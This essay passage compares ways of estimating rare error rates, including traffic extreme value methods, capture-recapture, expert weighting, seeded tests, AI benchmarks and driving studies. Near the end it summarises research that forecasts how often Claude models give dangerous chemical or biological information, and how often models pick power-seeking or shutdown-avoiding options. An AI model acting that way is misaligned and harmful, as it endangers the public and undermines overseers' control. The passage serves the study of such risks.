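For some errors, researchers can measure how close people came to an accident. Traffic engineers often use time to collision, the time until two vehicles would hit each other if neither changed speed or direction. A driver who overtakes and returns to the lane with one second to spare has come closer to a head-on crash than a driver with four seconds to spare, and at zero the vehicles collide. Extreme value theory describes how the values of a measurement become rarer as they become more extreme. Researchers can use it to fit a curve to the closest calls they have recorded, then extend the curve to zero to estimate how often crashes happen.

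They first choose a threshold of u seconds and keep only the events below it. If the threshold is strict enough, the amounts by which these events fall below it approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution. This has a scale, σ, and a shape, ξ, which controls how quickly the curve runs out. The probability that a close call ends in contact is then

(1 + ξ × u / σ)^(−1/ξ)

Multiplying this by the number of close calls per mile or per year gives a crash rate.

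Small changes in the shape can greatly change the estimated probability of a crash. With a threshold of 1.5 seconds, a scale of 0.4 and a shape of −0.2, the probability of contact is 0.25^5, about 1 in 1,000. With a shape of −0.25, it is about 1 in 66,000. Below −0.27, the curve ends before it reaches zero, so a crash appears impossible. In practice, the scale usually changes with the shape and offsets part of the difference, but the extrapolation remains very sensitive.

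The method also assumes that crashes are extreme cases of the same process that produces near misses. Researchers can check this in a driving simulator, where people can crash without getting hurt. In *Safety analysis of passing maneuvers using extreme value theory*, Farah and Azevedo (2017) used data from 100 drivers who overtook 1,287 times on simulated country roads and had nine head-on collisions. They removed the collisions and fitted a related extreme value curve to the 463 passes that ended with less than 1.5 seconds to spare. The curve gave a collision probability of 1.79%, compared with an actual share of 9 in 472, or 1.91%.

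This is a very good match, but the researchers had tried several cut-offs and kept the one that fitted best. The generalised Pareto version was much less stable. It estimated the collision risk per pass at 0.63% with a threshold of 0.25 seconds and 0.05% with a threshold of 1.5 seconds, compared with an actual figure of 0.70%.

Farah and Azevedo then applied the curves to another 100 drivers, who made 562 passes and again had nine collisions. The curve that had matched the first group so well predicted three. If three were the right expectation, nine or more collisions would occur by chance less than 0.4% of the time. Other versions that accounted for speeds and gaps predicted between three and 16. Traffic speeds varied more in the second experiment, which may explain much of the error, but anyone who extrapolates from one group of drivers to another will face differences of this kind.

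Tests on real roads have had mixed results. Songchitruksa and Tarko (2006), in *The extreme value theory approach to safety estimation*, watched 12 junctions for eight hours and estimated how many right-angle crashes to expect. At seven, the estimate fell within the range that past crash records supported. They calculated that three to six weeks of observation would match the precision of four years of crash counts. This would still be much faster than counting crashes, if the estimates are unbiased.

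In *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation*, Liu, Prato and Markkula (2026) predicted crash rates from close calls in simulated traffic at five junctions in Leeds, using a machine-learning model of human driving to control the vehicles. When they fitted a curve to each of five simulation runs and averaged the results, the predictions fell within the 95% range for actual crashes at all five junctions. When they pooled the runs before fitting, the predictions fell within the range at only three. At one junction, the same simulated traffic produced a prediction of 1.79 crashes a year with averaging and 0.01 with pooling. The actual figure was one a year, with a range from 0.21 to 2.92, so even a prediction within the range could be several times too high or too low.

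Where there are no crashes, researchers can at least check whether the curve fits the most severe near misses. *Real-time risk estimation for active road safety* (2024) did this with sensor data from Waymo's cars. Its model overestimated the number of severe near misses and underestimated the number of milder ones. The overestimate is worrying because the extrapolation to crashes starts from the severe near misses.

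Some crashes may not be extreme versions of near misses. Using recordings of everyday driving from the 100-Car study, Jonasson and Rootzen (2014), in *Internal validation of near-crashes in naturalistic driving studies*, found a severe discrepancy between crashes into the vehicle ahead and near-crashes of the same kind. One possible reason is that a driver who brakes late has seen the car in front, while a driver looking at a phone may not brake at all. If so, we would learn little about drivers who never looked up by collecting more cases of late braking.

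### Why a fixed ratio is a weak substitute

Many safety managers use a much simpler calculation. In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an insurance company, proposed that for every major injury at work there were 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents without injury. This ratio became known as Heinrich's triangle. If it were constant, a manager who counted 3,000 accidents without injury could expect about ten major injuries.

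The ratio of near misses to collisions depends heavily on what counts as a near miss. In Farah and Azevedo's first experiment, there were 51 near misses per collision if a near miss means less than 1.5 seconds to spare, but only 13 if it means less than half a second. The ratio also varied between experiments, falling to about 18 in the second under the 1.5-second definition. Someone using the first experiment's ratio would have expected three collisions in the second instead of the nine that occurred, which is no better than the extreme value curve's prediction.

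A fixed ratio also ignores how severe the near misses are. If drivers start leaving a margin of 0.2 seconds instead of 1.2, the number of near misses may stay the same while the danger rises sharply. Extreme value theory does account for severity. *What is the relation between crashes from crash databases and near-crashes* reports that the relation is still unknown for cyclists and that using near-crashes as a substitute for crashes is debated. People may also reduce minor accidents without affecting major ones. Buying safer scissors for an office, for example, reduces cut fingers but not the chance that the lift will fail.

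### Estimating the errors that two records missed

Capture–recapture began as a way to count wild animals. Biologists catch some fish, mark them, release them and later catch another batch. If a tenth of the second batch is marked, the first catch was probably about a tenth of all the fish. The same reasoning can estimate how many errors are missing from both of two incomplete records.

Suppose pharmacists who review a hospital's charts find 60 wrong doses in a month, and nurses report 40. Twelve of the errors are on both lists. The pharmacists therefore found 12 of the nurses' 40 errors, or 30%. If they found 30% of all errors, the total must be 60/0.3, or 200. In general,

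N = n1 × n2 / m

where n1 and n2 are the lengths of the two lists and m is the number of errors on both. The lists contain 88 different errors between them, so about 112 are on neither. With so few matches the result is imprecise. A standard correction for small samples gives 191 errors, with a 95% interval from about 117 to 265.

The calculation assumes that someone can tell when two entries describe the same error. If the nurses write "wrong dose, Tuesday" and the pharmacists can't find the matching chart, m will be too low and the estimate too high. The calculation also assumes that being on one list makes an error no more or less likely to be on the other. This is often false, because some errors are easier to see than others.

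Suppose there are 200 errors, and each of two groups of reviewers finds 50 of the 100 obvious ones and 10 of the 100 subtle ones. Each list will contain about 60 errors, with about 26 on both (25 obvious and one subtle), so the formula gives 60 × 60/26, or about 138. That is almost a third too low, even though neither group influenced the other. This could happen in practice, since some errors in Panko's spreadsheet research were far harder to find than others. Errors that neither group can recognise do not affect the estimate at all.

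The estimate can also be too high. If pharmacists skip charts that nurses have already reported, fewer errors appear on both lists. With six matches instead of 12, the estimate doubles to 400. Statisticians can model some of these connections if they have three or more lists, but they still have to assume something about the errors that appear on no list.

Capture–recapture can't estimate an error rate when reviewers find no errors, because the formula becomes zero divided by zero. It may still help researchers interpret such a record. They can estimate what share of similar but more common errors reviewers find, then use that share as the detection probability when correcting the upper limit on the rare error's rate. This works only if the rare error is about as easy to find as the common ones.

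### Asking experts

When there are no useful data, researchers can ask people who know the work to estimate the error rate, but it is hard to decide whose estimates to trust. Cooke's Classical Model, which Roger Cooke developed in the late 1980s and early 1990s, gives more weight to experts who do well on "seed questions", whose answers the researchers already know.

*Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices* (2019) used the method. Each expert privately gave a lowest plausible, a highest plausible and a best estimate for future price changes. They also answered questions about past price changes. The forecast gave the most weight to the experts whose answers about the past were most accurate and informative.

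An expert's score has two parts. Calibration measures whether the true answers fall inside the expert's ranges as often as they should. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) explains that a well-calibrated expert's 25% ranges contain the truth a quarter of the time. Informativeness rewards narrow ranges, since anyone can be right by giving a very wide one, such as a price change between −100% and 1,000%. Researchers multiply the two parts to get the expert's weight. *Aggregating predictions from experts* (2019) notes that experts who do badly can receive a weight of zero.

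Cooke and Goossens compared ways of combining experts' judgements in 45 studies. Cooke's weights scored higher than equal weights in 44 of them and were the best of three approaches in 27. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out that the comparison used the same seed questions to set the weights and to judge the results, which favours Cooke's method. A fairer test leaves out one question, sets the weights with the others and predicts the missing answer. *Reconciliation of expert priors for quantities and events* (2023) did this for Cooke's method and found that a Bayesian alternative usually scored better. The alternative had a smaller advantage over Cooke's weights than over individual experts, so testing experts probably helps, but less than 44 out of 45 suggests.

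Researchers usually have too few seed questions to judge calibration well. Suppose one expert's 90% ranges contain the truth 90% of the time, and an overconfident colleague's contain it only 80% of the time. On ten questions, the first expert has a 74% chance of giving at least nine ranges that contain the truth, but the colleague still has a 38% chance. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation* cites Bolger and Rowe's calculation that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgements.

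It is even harder to judge experts on very small probabilities. If one expert says that an error happens once in 100,000 opportunities and another says once in a million, both expect a thousand opportunities to pass without an error. Researchers would need to observe hundreds of thousands of opportunities to tell who was closer, and could then use those observations instead of the experts. They could test the experts on rare events with good records, such as airline crashes, but someone who knows the rate of airline crashes may have no idea how often an office worker invents a meeting.

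Good performance on ordinary seed questions is therefore weak evidence that an expert can accurately estimate a probability of one in a million. The teams in the Halden study were also experts, and they disagreed widely about much larger probabilities. In Panko's story of the wrong-pedal study, the director wrongly expected the slip to be too rare to measure. Agreement between experts and HRA is not always independent support, because the NRC's newer HRA method, IDHEAS, uses error probabilities that a structured panel of experts estimated.

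### Which methods can reach one in a million?

A direct test of people would need 3 million error-free trials to put an upper limit of one in a million on the human error rate. The calculated alternatives need very different amounts of data:

| Method | What an estimate of one in a million would require | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Human reliability analysis | Several steps that must all fail, each with its own probability | A factor of 10 to 100 between teams at much higher probabilities; in the nurse example, dependence alone could add a factor of 35 to 10,000 |
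| Extreme value theory | A few hundred close calls and a measure of how close they came | A factor of three for new drivers in one simulator; more than 100 between two ways of fitting the Leeds data |
| Capture–recapture | About 200 million opportunities, if the lists catch 30% and 20% of errors | About 40% either way with 12 matches and independent lists; an unknown bias otherwise |
| Expert judgement | Experts willing to give a figure | Unknown at this level |

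Extreme value theory looks most useful for driving, where cameras can record many close calls and the distance from a crash has an obvious meaning. If one opportunity in a thousand produces a close call, 500,000 opportunities would produce about 500. A direct test would need six times as many opportunities, with no errors in any of them. But it is hard to say what would count as a close call for an office error such as inventing a meeting. For these errors, HRA and expert judgement may be the only calculations available, though capture–recapture can help if reviewers have already found some cases.

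Even a very uncertain estimate can settle a comparison if the difference is large enough. Suppose analysts calculate a human error rate of one in a million and think they could be wrong by a factor of 100 in either direction. The true rate could be as high as 1 in 10,000. An AI system that makes the error once in 1,000 opportunities would still make it at least ten times as often as people do. But if the system made it five times in a million, the estimate would be too uncertain to show whether its error rate was higher or lower than the human rate.

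## Can rare errors be brought out by testing people and AI systems?

Researchers can measure a rare error much more easily by creating the situation in which it happens. They can then count how often people make the mistake, instead of calculating a rate from assumptions that are hard to check. But people behave differently when a rare situation becomes common, and test-makers often choose questions because an AI system has already got them wrong.

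### Planting rare cases among ordinary ones

Airport security officers look at X-rays of thousands of bags, almost none of which contain a bomb. If one bag in a million did, an airport would have to screen 300 million bags to see how its staff handled 300 bombs, and it might never learn about the ones they missed. Many airports therefore use software that adds a picture of a weapon or bomb to the X-ray of an ordinary bag. When an officer presses a button to report one of these fake threats, the software shows a message that it was not real. With one fake threat in every 100 bags, 300 tests take only 30,000 bags. The software also records every fake threat that an officer overlooks, so practically all of these errors are detected.

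In a seeded test, testers plant known rare cases among ordinary ones. Known cases are also useful where nobody normally knows the right answer. In a criminal investigation, for example, a fingerprint examiner's wrong match may never be discovered. In 2011, Ulery and colleagues tested examiners with pairs of prints of known origin. Wrong matches were rare, and far more examiners missed a true match than made a wrong one.

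Fingerprint examiners can make a wrong match only when two prints come from different fingers, and can miss a match only when they come from the same finger, so the two error rates need separate denominators. If examiners wrongly match one in a thousand pairs from different fingers, an examiner who compares 50 of these pairs has about a 5% chance of making even one wrong match. Researchers would need about 100 such examiners to see five wrong matches.

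An employer could give office staff and an AI note-taker the same test by leaving a cancelled meeting in the calendar and asking for minutes of every meeting that week. Suppose 2% of staff invent minutes for the cancelled meeting. If one in every 500 meetings in the calendar is a cancelled one that nobody removed, the rate in ordinary work is 0.02 × 1/500, or one invented set of minutes per 25,000 meetings. Testing a few hundred people could provide that estimate, which would otherwise require checking tens of thousands of meetings, but only if people behave in the test as they do at work.

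### People miss more when there is less to find

Testing often doesn't bring out rare errors. Wolfe and colleagues showed in 2005 that people who search images for a target miss a larger share of the targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Seeded tests, which plant cases for people to find, make those cases more common, so people may miss a smaller share of them than they would outside the test.

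*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analyses two experiments in which students sorted pictures of white blood cells into cancerous and healthy ones. Three specialists had supplied the correct answers. The students knew what share of the cells would be cancerous, and after some practice they received no feedback. As cancerous cells became rarer, the students missed a larger share of them and raised fewer false alarms. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells on average.

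Part of this is what a sensible person would do. To make as few mistakes as possible, a student should call a cell cancerous only if the evidence outweighs the odds against it. When half the cells are cancerous, the slightest evidence is enough. When 10% are, the cell's appearance has to be more than nine times as likely in a cancerous cell as in a healthy one, and when 1% are, more than 99 times. Suppose the two kinds of cell differ in appearance by two standard deviations, with a normal distribution for each. A student who follows this rule perfectly would then make these errors:

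| Share of cells that are cancerous | Cancerous cells missed | Healthy cells called cancerous | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16% | 16% | 16% |
| 10% | 54% | 1.8% | 7.0% |
| 1% | 90% | 0.05% | 0.95% |

The student's eyesight and knowledge are the same in every row. The two standard deviations are an assumption, so the closeness of 54% to the experiment's 51.1% proves little. But the table shows how a person can make fewer errors overall while missing nearly every rare case. Epping and colleagues treat the effect as a bias because a missed cancer is usually worse than a false alarm. If it is nine times as bad, a student who sees 10% cancerous cells should use the same standard of evidence as one who sees 50%.

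A test in which half the cases are positive can therefore make people look much better at finding rare cases than they are at work. Suppose an image classifier judges each picture separately and misses 20% of the cancerous cells however rare they are. It would do slightly worse than the person in the first row of the table but far better than the same person in the last row.

The bias is reversed for false alarms, such as phantom braking. If researchers put a real obstacle around every second bend in a driving simulator, drivers will probably start braking for shadows, and the test will overstate how often they do so on an ordinary road.

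Combining more people's votes doesn't always reduce errors. Epping and colleagues combined the votes of up to seven students on each cell, which lowered nearly all the error rates. But when 10% of the cells were cancerous, larger groups missed more of them than single students did. If each voter misses a cancerous cell with probability 0.511, a majority of three misses it with probability 0.516 and a majority of seven with probability 0.524. When testers use majority votes as the answer key, an AI system that correctly spots a cancerous cell most voters missed will be marked wrong.

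In a second study, Epping and colleagues used DiagnosUs, a platform on which people compete to label medical images. Cancerous cells appeared in 20% of the images to label. Participants also saw images with known answers, which gave them feedback. They missed fewer cancerous cells in the other images when half of the feedback images, rather than 20%, showed cancerous cells. Asking for a probability instead of a yes or no also reduced misses.

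Officers also get feedback on the fake threats in airport scanners, so these tests may make them more alert. The measured miss rate would then apply only to officers who regularly see fake threats, and would probably understate the miss rate at airports without them.

### Errors on questions too easy to fail

People also make mistakes when nothing about the task is difficult. If a psychologist shows someone two lights, one far brighter than the other, and asks which is brighter, the person will sooner or later press the wrong button after blinking or thinking about lunch. The lapse rate is the share of errors on trials like this, which are too easy to fail for any other reason. Psychologists include it when they model how accuracy depends on difficulty:

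P(correct) = g + (1 − g − λ) × F(x)

Here g is the chance of guessing correctly, λ is the lapse rate, and F(x) rises from 0 to 1 as the difference x between the lights grows. Once the difference is obvious, F(x) is 1 and accuracy is 1 − λ. With a lapse rate of 2%, accuracy can't exceed 98% however bright the second light becomes. If psychologists leave λ out of the formula, a single slip on an easy trial can make a person's eyesight look worse than it is.

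Lapses are one source of the noise that hides rare errors in human data, and asking everyone the same question twice can reduce it. Suppose 2% of answers are wrong because of lapses, and one person in a thousand really misunderstands the question. In one round, about 2.1% of answers will be wrong, and the extra 0.1% will be very hard to detect. If lapses are independent, only 0.04% of people will lapse both times, while the 0.1% who misunderstand the question will get it wrong both times. Most repeated errors will then come from the misunderstanding, provided the second question comes late enough that people don't just repeat an answer they remember.

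*Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, the study that gave people the same questions twice, found many errors that lapses do not explain. In one question, soup is on a table, someone turns on the stove, and participants choose whether the soup gets warmer or colder. People often choose "warmer", although they do well when the soup is on the stove. Across the test, 142 people averaged 71%, compared with 87% for GPT-5.2 and 90% for DeepSeek-R1. Participants in a second group even justified the mistakes they repeated. The questions are somewhat ambiguous, since participants choose only which of two outcomes is more likely, but people are unlikely to repeat and justify an answer they chose by accident.

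Test-makers who try to write easy questions can still write ones that people often get wrong. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all failed to solve a simple test* describes ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles that its makers meant to be easy for people and hard for AI. More than 400 people tried it and scored 60% on average.

### What did Humanity's First Exam measure?

Humanity's First Exam, the Google test with the steaming mugs, is the most direct attempt so far to measure how often AI models fail at things people find easy. Kelly and colleagues first collected absurd mistakes that people had posted on social media after new models came out. They used a pilot set of 500 questions to group the mistakes under 23 basic abilities, such as counting objects or following a rule, then wrote new questions for each ability.

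They asked five models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI each new question four times in May and June 2026. They kept a question only if at least one of its 20 answers was wrong. It also had to be simple to explain, solvable without special knowledge, and so easy that failure by a leading model would look absurd. This left 321 questions, called seeds.

The final test has 136 seed prompts, each with three variants, for a total of 544 prompts covering 20 of the abilities. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, explains that the variants change the wording, objects or layout but keep the logic. Google keeps 432 of the prompts private so that developers can't train models on the answers.

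Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models and scored them in several ways. The top five models scored 96% to 98% on the ordinary measure, the share of correct answers on a single try. They also solved every family of four prompts at least once in four attempts, so no family was beyond their ability. On the strictest measure, a model passes a family only if it answers all four prompts correctly four times each, which takes 16 correct answers. The top five averaged 85.8% on this measure.

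GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 97.8% on a single try and 92.4% on the strict measure. According to Faisal, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7% on the strict measure, and the weakest of the 18 models scored 18.6%. If Astra's errors had been spread evenly and independently over all the prompts, it would have passed only about 70% of families (0.978^16). It scored much higher because its errors were concentrated in a few families. Users who can identify those kinds of question can avoid them, but a user who regularly needs one of them answered may see failures far more often than 2.2% of the time.

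Visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped much less with images than with text. The share is high partly because 316 of the 544 prompts include an image, according to Rojas. But the models still made about twice as many errors per image prompt as per text prompt, or more if some of the errors not caused by visual perception were also on image prompts.

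### How did people do on the same questions?

Four independent human raters also answered the seeds, but under much easier rules. Faisal reports that every seed in the final test received at least three correct answers and that the raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt. They got about one answer in eleven wrong, compared with one in 45 for Astra. The two rates are not fully comparable, because Astra's also covers the variants, but they do not support the idea that people almost never fail these questions.

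The raters' average may even be too high, because the rule that at least three of four must be right removes questions that people find hard. A question that people get right with probability p passes with probability

p⁴ + 4p³(1 − p)

With four raters per question, a question that 30% of adults get wrong still has a 65% chance of passing. When such a question passes, its raters average 84% correct, although the true figure for adults is 70%. Even a perfect result from four raters is weak evidence, because the error rate could still be as high as 53% (the exact 95% upper limit). Four raters are too few to avoid the weaknesses that Wei and colleagues found in other human baselines.

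The raters had one attempt each, so nobody knows how they would have scored on the strict measure. If their errors were independent and equally likely on every prompt, they would answer all 16 prompts correctly with probability 0.908^16, or 21%. If each rater either always or never understood a given family, the result would be 90.8%. The true figure probably lies between the two, since people tend to repeat their mistakes but also have lapses. People could therefore beat the top five models' average of 85.8% or do about as badly as the weakest model.

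To narrow it, researchers would have to give the same people all four prompts in each family on several occasions, far enough apart for them to forget their answers. One person would have to give 2,176 answers to attempt every family four times, which would take about 18 hours at 30 seconds each, so a few dozen participants could each take a share of the families. They would have to follow the same rules as the models, with the same images and no chance to correct an answer. Researchers should then recheck the wrong answers by hand.

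### Choosing questions because a model failed them

Kelly and colleagues wanted a test that would not be too easy for current models, and discarding questions that every model always gets right is a reasonable way to get one. But discarding them makes the test unsuitable for estimating how often models fail at easy questions in general, or for deciding whether they fail more often than people.

Suppose a model and a person each answer the same 10,000 everyday questions. The model always fails 100 of them and the person always fails a different 100, so they are equally reliable. If a test-maker keeps only the questions the model failed, the model will score 0% and the person 100%. Keeping only the questions the person failed will reverse the scores. This can happen even if every question is clear and correctly marked.

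In Humanity's First Exam the selection was much milder, because a question qualified if the models got it wrong once in 20 answers. If all five models had a 1% chance of error on each answer, the question would still qualify 18% of the time, and many of these chance failures would disappear on a second try. The leading models in the results are also newer than the five used to choose the seeds, so the selection affects them only as far as they share the older models' weaknesses. The test also excluded questions that two or more of the four raters got wrong, which favours people. Despite both selection effects, the best models scored higher than people on a single try.

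Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge that inspired the newer test's name, shows how much this kind of filter can lower a score. Its makers rejected any question that an AI model could answer at the time, according to the University of Sydney's *AI is failing Humanity's Last Exam* (2026). When they released the test in early 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 2.7%. The Decoder's *Frontier models fail hard at "Humanity's Last Exam"* reports that the makers started with 70,000 questions and that 13,000 were too hard for the models. The models therefore failed about 19% of the original questions, far fewer than a score of 2.7% suggests.

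Even 19% doesn't show how often models fail at expert questions in general. Epoch AI, a research group, notes that contributors were competing for a $500,000 prize pool, which gave them good reason to submit questions the models would get wrong. Only questions the models got wrong went on to human reviewers.

Choosing the questions before anyone answers them would be fairer, for example by drawing at random from tasks that people give to AI systems, but most of these questions will be too easy to reveal much about people or AI systems. Test-makers who prefer to filter questions should publish the number they discarded and test people on the discarded ones too, so that readers can calculate error rates on all the candidate questions for both models and people. For example, a model that fails 300 out of 10,000 candidates has an error rate of 3% on the candidates, whatever it scores on the 300.

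### Measuring an AI error that happens once in a billion

Testers can run a model millions of times, so they can measure error rates that are too low to measure in people. But even with a model, running enough tests to see an error that happens once in a billion tries is expensive.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, looked for methods that need less computation. They studied how often three very small language models would each produce a particular next token (a word or part of a word) after random input. To find the true probabilities, they ran the models on about 4.3 billion inputs for each of eight kinds of text. They selected tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs. With so few runs, counting how often the token appears almost always gives zero.

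One group of methods, called importance sampling, deliberately uses inputs that are likely to produce the rare output and then corrects for having done so. Suppose a model fails only when a prompt contains a certain word, which appears in one prompt in a million, and then fails 30% of the time. The true failure rate is 0.3 per million. A researcher writes 1,000 prompts, puts the word in half of them, and sees 150 failures. The word is 500,000 times as common in these prompts as in ordinary ones, so each failure counts as only 1/500,000 of a failure. The estimate is

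150 / 500,000 / 1,000 = 0.3 per million

which is correct, although 1,000 ordinary prompts would almost certainly have contained no failure at all. The hard part is finding out which prompts make the model fail. Wu and Hilton did this by calculating which changes to the input would raise the model's score for the rare token.

Activation extrapolation doesn't need examples of failure. Before a model picks a token, it calculates a score for every possible token. Researchers can record how the internal numbers behind these scores vary on ordinary inputs and estimate how often a rare token would get the highest score. Wu and Hilton's best version splits each run's numbers into two parts and combines every first part with every second part. If the parts are independent, 65,536 runs provide about 4.3 billion artificial ones.

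Importance sampling gave the most accurate estimates, and both approaches beat simple counting, though the simplest form of activation extrapolation did so only barely. Wu and Hilton scored an estimate q of a true probability p with the formula

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

A perfect estimate scores 0, one ten times too high scores 1.4, and one ten times too low scores 6.7. The larger penalty for underestimates seems right for a dangerous error. However, many of the raw estimates were zero, for which the formula is undefined, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's estimates using tokens whose true probabilities they knew. Someone who needs the method because the true probability is unknown could not make this adjustment. A single token after random text is also much simpler than a mistake such as inventing a meeting, which may take several sentences.

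### Forecasting failures from the worst prompts

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) applied extreme value theory to larger models, much as traffic researchers use it to predict crashes from near misses. A model's answer to a prompt either contains the failure or doesn't, but the probability of failure can be anywhere between 0 and 1. A prompt that produces the failure once in a thousand answers is therefore like a near miss. Jones and colleagues measured this probability for a few hundred prompts and extrapolated from the ten highest values to a much larger number of prompts.

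The method assumes that when the number of prompts grows tenfold, the logarithm of the highest failure probability shrinks by a constant factor. Suppose the worst of 100 prompts has a failure probability of 10^−3, and the worst of 1,000 has one of 10^−2. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from −3 to −2. If it keeps shrinking by a third, it will be −1.33 for 10,000 prompts and −0.89 for 100,000, which means probabilities of about 5% and 13%. A developer who had tested only 1,000 prompts, and perhaps never seen the failure, would have good reason to expect it after release.

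In their main experiments, Jones and colleagues forecast how likely Anthropic's Claude models were to give particular pieces of information about making dangerous chemicals and biological substances. They had up to 100,000 prompts for each substance, so they could compare the forecasts with what happened. They also tried a simpler method that fits a log-normal distribution to all the prompts instead of only the worst ten. Their average errors on a logarithmic scale correspond to these factors:

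| Quantity forecast | Extreme value method | Log-normal method |
|---|---|---|
| Failure probability of the worst prompt | 50 | 250 |
| Share of prompts above a chosen failure probability | 6 to 7 | 2,000 to 11,000 |
| Chance of at least one failure across all prompts, from 1,000 test prompts | 20 | 320 |

For the worst prompt, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. Since the average error was a factor of 50, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. A developer can't tell in advance whether a particular forecast will be close or far off. However, only 34% of the forecasts were too low, compared with 72% for the log-normal method, so the errors were more often on the cautious side.

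The forecasts were more accurate in a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which Jones and colleagues generated whole answers and checked them for a keyword. The forecast for the worst prompt was off by a factor of about 1.5 on average. The researchers also forecast what share of instructions would lead a model to choose options such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown in multiple-choice questions. Those forecasts were off by a factor of about 11 on average.

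None of the forecasts went beyond a thousand times as many prompts as the test set, because checking larger forecasts would have cost too much. They also depend on users writing the same kinds of prompts as the testers. People trying to get around a model's safeguards will not, and ordinary users may change what they ask once a model becomes more capable. Within those limits, developers can use the method to anticipate failures that a normal test would miss, but a forecast that is off by a factor of 20 or 50 is too imprecise to settle a close comparison with people.

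### Why the same methods don't work on people

The obvious human equivalent of a prompt's failure probability is the share of people who get a question wrong. Researchers could give 1,000 questions to 100 people each, take the ten questions with the most errors, and extrapolate to a million questions. But testing 100 people can't measure an error probability much below 1%. For many failures, researchers can read the probability directly from a language model's calculations, even if it is one in a billion, so Jones and colleagues could use prompts that had never visibly failed. Researchers can't read such probabilities from a person's brain, and they can't estimate them by asking one person the same question 100 times, because the person will remember it after the first.

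The difference also affects which errors are found. Developers can search for prompts that make a model fail, and Jones and colleagues warn that such a search may find failures too rare to occur in practice. Suppose testers run a model 5 million times and find one absurd answer. They show the question to 50 people, who all answer correctly, and report that AI makes a mistake no human would make. The model's measured error rate is 0.2 per million, but the 95% upper limit on the human error rate after 50 correct answers is 5.8%, which is 290,000 times higher.

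## What do cameras in ordinary cars show about unrecorded driving errors?

Every day, motorists supply the millions of tries that fifty volunteers can't. Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year, so an error that people make once in 10 million miles would happen around 320,000 times a year. Researchers can look for such errors in police reports, which cover nearly all of these miles but leave out most mistakes. Cameras in a few thousand cars record far more of the mistakes their drivers make, though those cars account for a tiny share of the miles.

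### What police reports leave out

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, cite a government estimate that more than half of US crashes in 2019, and about a third of those in which someone was hurt, were never reported to the police. Some drivers don't report a crash because they want to avoid a higher insurance premium (IIHS, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026), and the law often doesn't require a report. California and Texas set the reporting threshold at $1,000 of damage, and Arizona sets it at $300.

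Nobody knows exactly how many crashes go unreported. For crashes that damage only property, Waymo gives two figures from the same government source, 60% unreported in one place and 69.7% in another. To correct a police count, researchers would multiply it by 2.5 using the lower figure or by 3.3 using the higher one, which makes the estimated human crash rate about a third higher.

Robotaxi companies have had to follow much stricter reporting rules than ordinary drivers. In 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, began requiring them to report any physical contact, and it did not raise that threshold until June 2025. One company reported that its car had scraped its underside while turning into a car park, which most motorists would not have reported to anyone.

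Researchers also can't combine police reports with national mileage figures to calculate a crash rate for slow, crowded city streets, where robotaxis do much of their driving. Officers record where a crash happened, but the mileage figures don't show what kinds of road people drove on, according to UMTRI's *Groundbreaking new approach to generating human-driver benchmarks* (2023).

Comparing two crash rates can mislead if one counts crashes and the other counts crashed vehicles. In 2022 US police recorded about 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A robotaxi company counts each of its own vehicles that crashes, so Waymo warns against comparing its rate with a count of crashes. That comparison would make a fleet exactly as safe as other drivers look nearly 80% more dangerous.

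Even after correcting for all of this, researchers learn nothing about errors that caused no crash. To study those errors, they have to watch people drive.

### How a naturalistic driving study works

In a naturalistic driving study, researchers install cameras and sensors in the cars that people use every day and record them for months, without telling the drivers where to go or what to do. The cameras usually film the road and the driver's face and hands. Sensors record speed, position and sudden movements, and radar may measure the distance to the car in front.

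The recordings are too long to watch in full. The 100-Car Study, the first large study of this kind, produced about 43,000 hours, which would take one person more than 20 years of full-time work. Researchers therefore use software to find triggers, such as very hard braking, a sharp swerve or a rapidly shrinking gap to the car in front, and trained reviewers watch the video around each one. They decide whether it shows a crash, a near-crash or a false alarm, and note what the driver was doing. They usually also review a random sample of ordinary driving to see how often people do the same things without consequences.

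The triggers largely determine which errors the study can detect. If a driver rolls gently through a stop sign at an empty junction, no trigger goes off and probably nobody watches the clip. Phantom braking is easier to detect, because braking hard for a shadow sets off the same trigger as braking hard for a child. The reviewers would see an empty road and probably discard the clip as a false alarm. Researchers could measure how often humans brake this way by counting the cases among the discarded clips.

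The main advantage of video over police reports is that reviewers can search old recordings for a type of error that nobody had named when the recordings were made. A police officer can only fill in the boxes on the form.

The Virginia Tech Transportation Institute's 100-Car Study (2006) used in-car cameras to record 241 drivers in the Washington area over about 2 million miles. Its reviewers had complete data for 69 crashes and identified 761 near-crashes. Fewer than one in five crashes were reported to the police. In nearly 80% of the crashes, the driver had looked away from the road just before the danger arose, something police officers can rarely establish afterwards.

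SHRP 2, a much larger study named after a federal highway research programme, recorded about 3,500 drivers over some 35 million miles at six US sites. It captured more than a thousand crashes, many of them only a tyre hitting a kerb, and thousands of near-crashes. In 2016 Dingus and colleagues analysed 905 of the more serious crashes and found error, impairment, fatigue or distraction in almost 90%. In the samples of ordinary driving, people were doing something distracting about half the time. Police files can't be used to measure how common distraction is in ordinary driving, because they cover only drives that ended in a crash.

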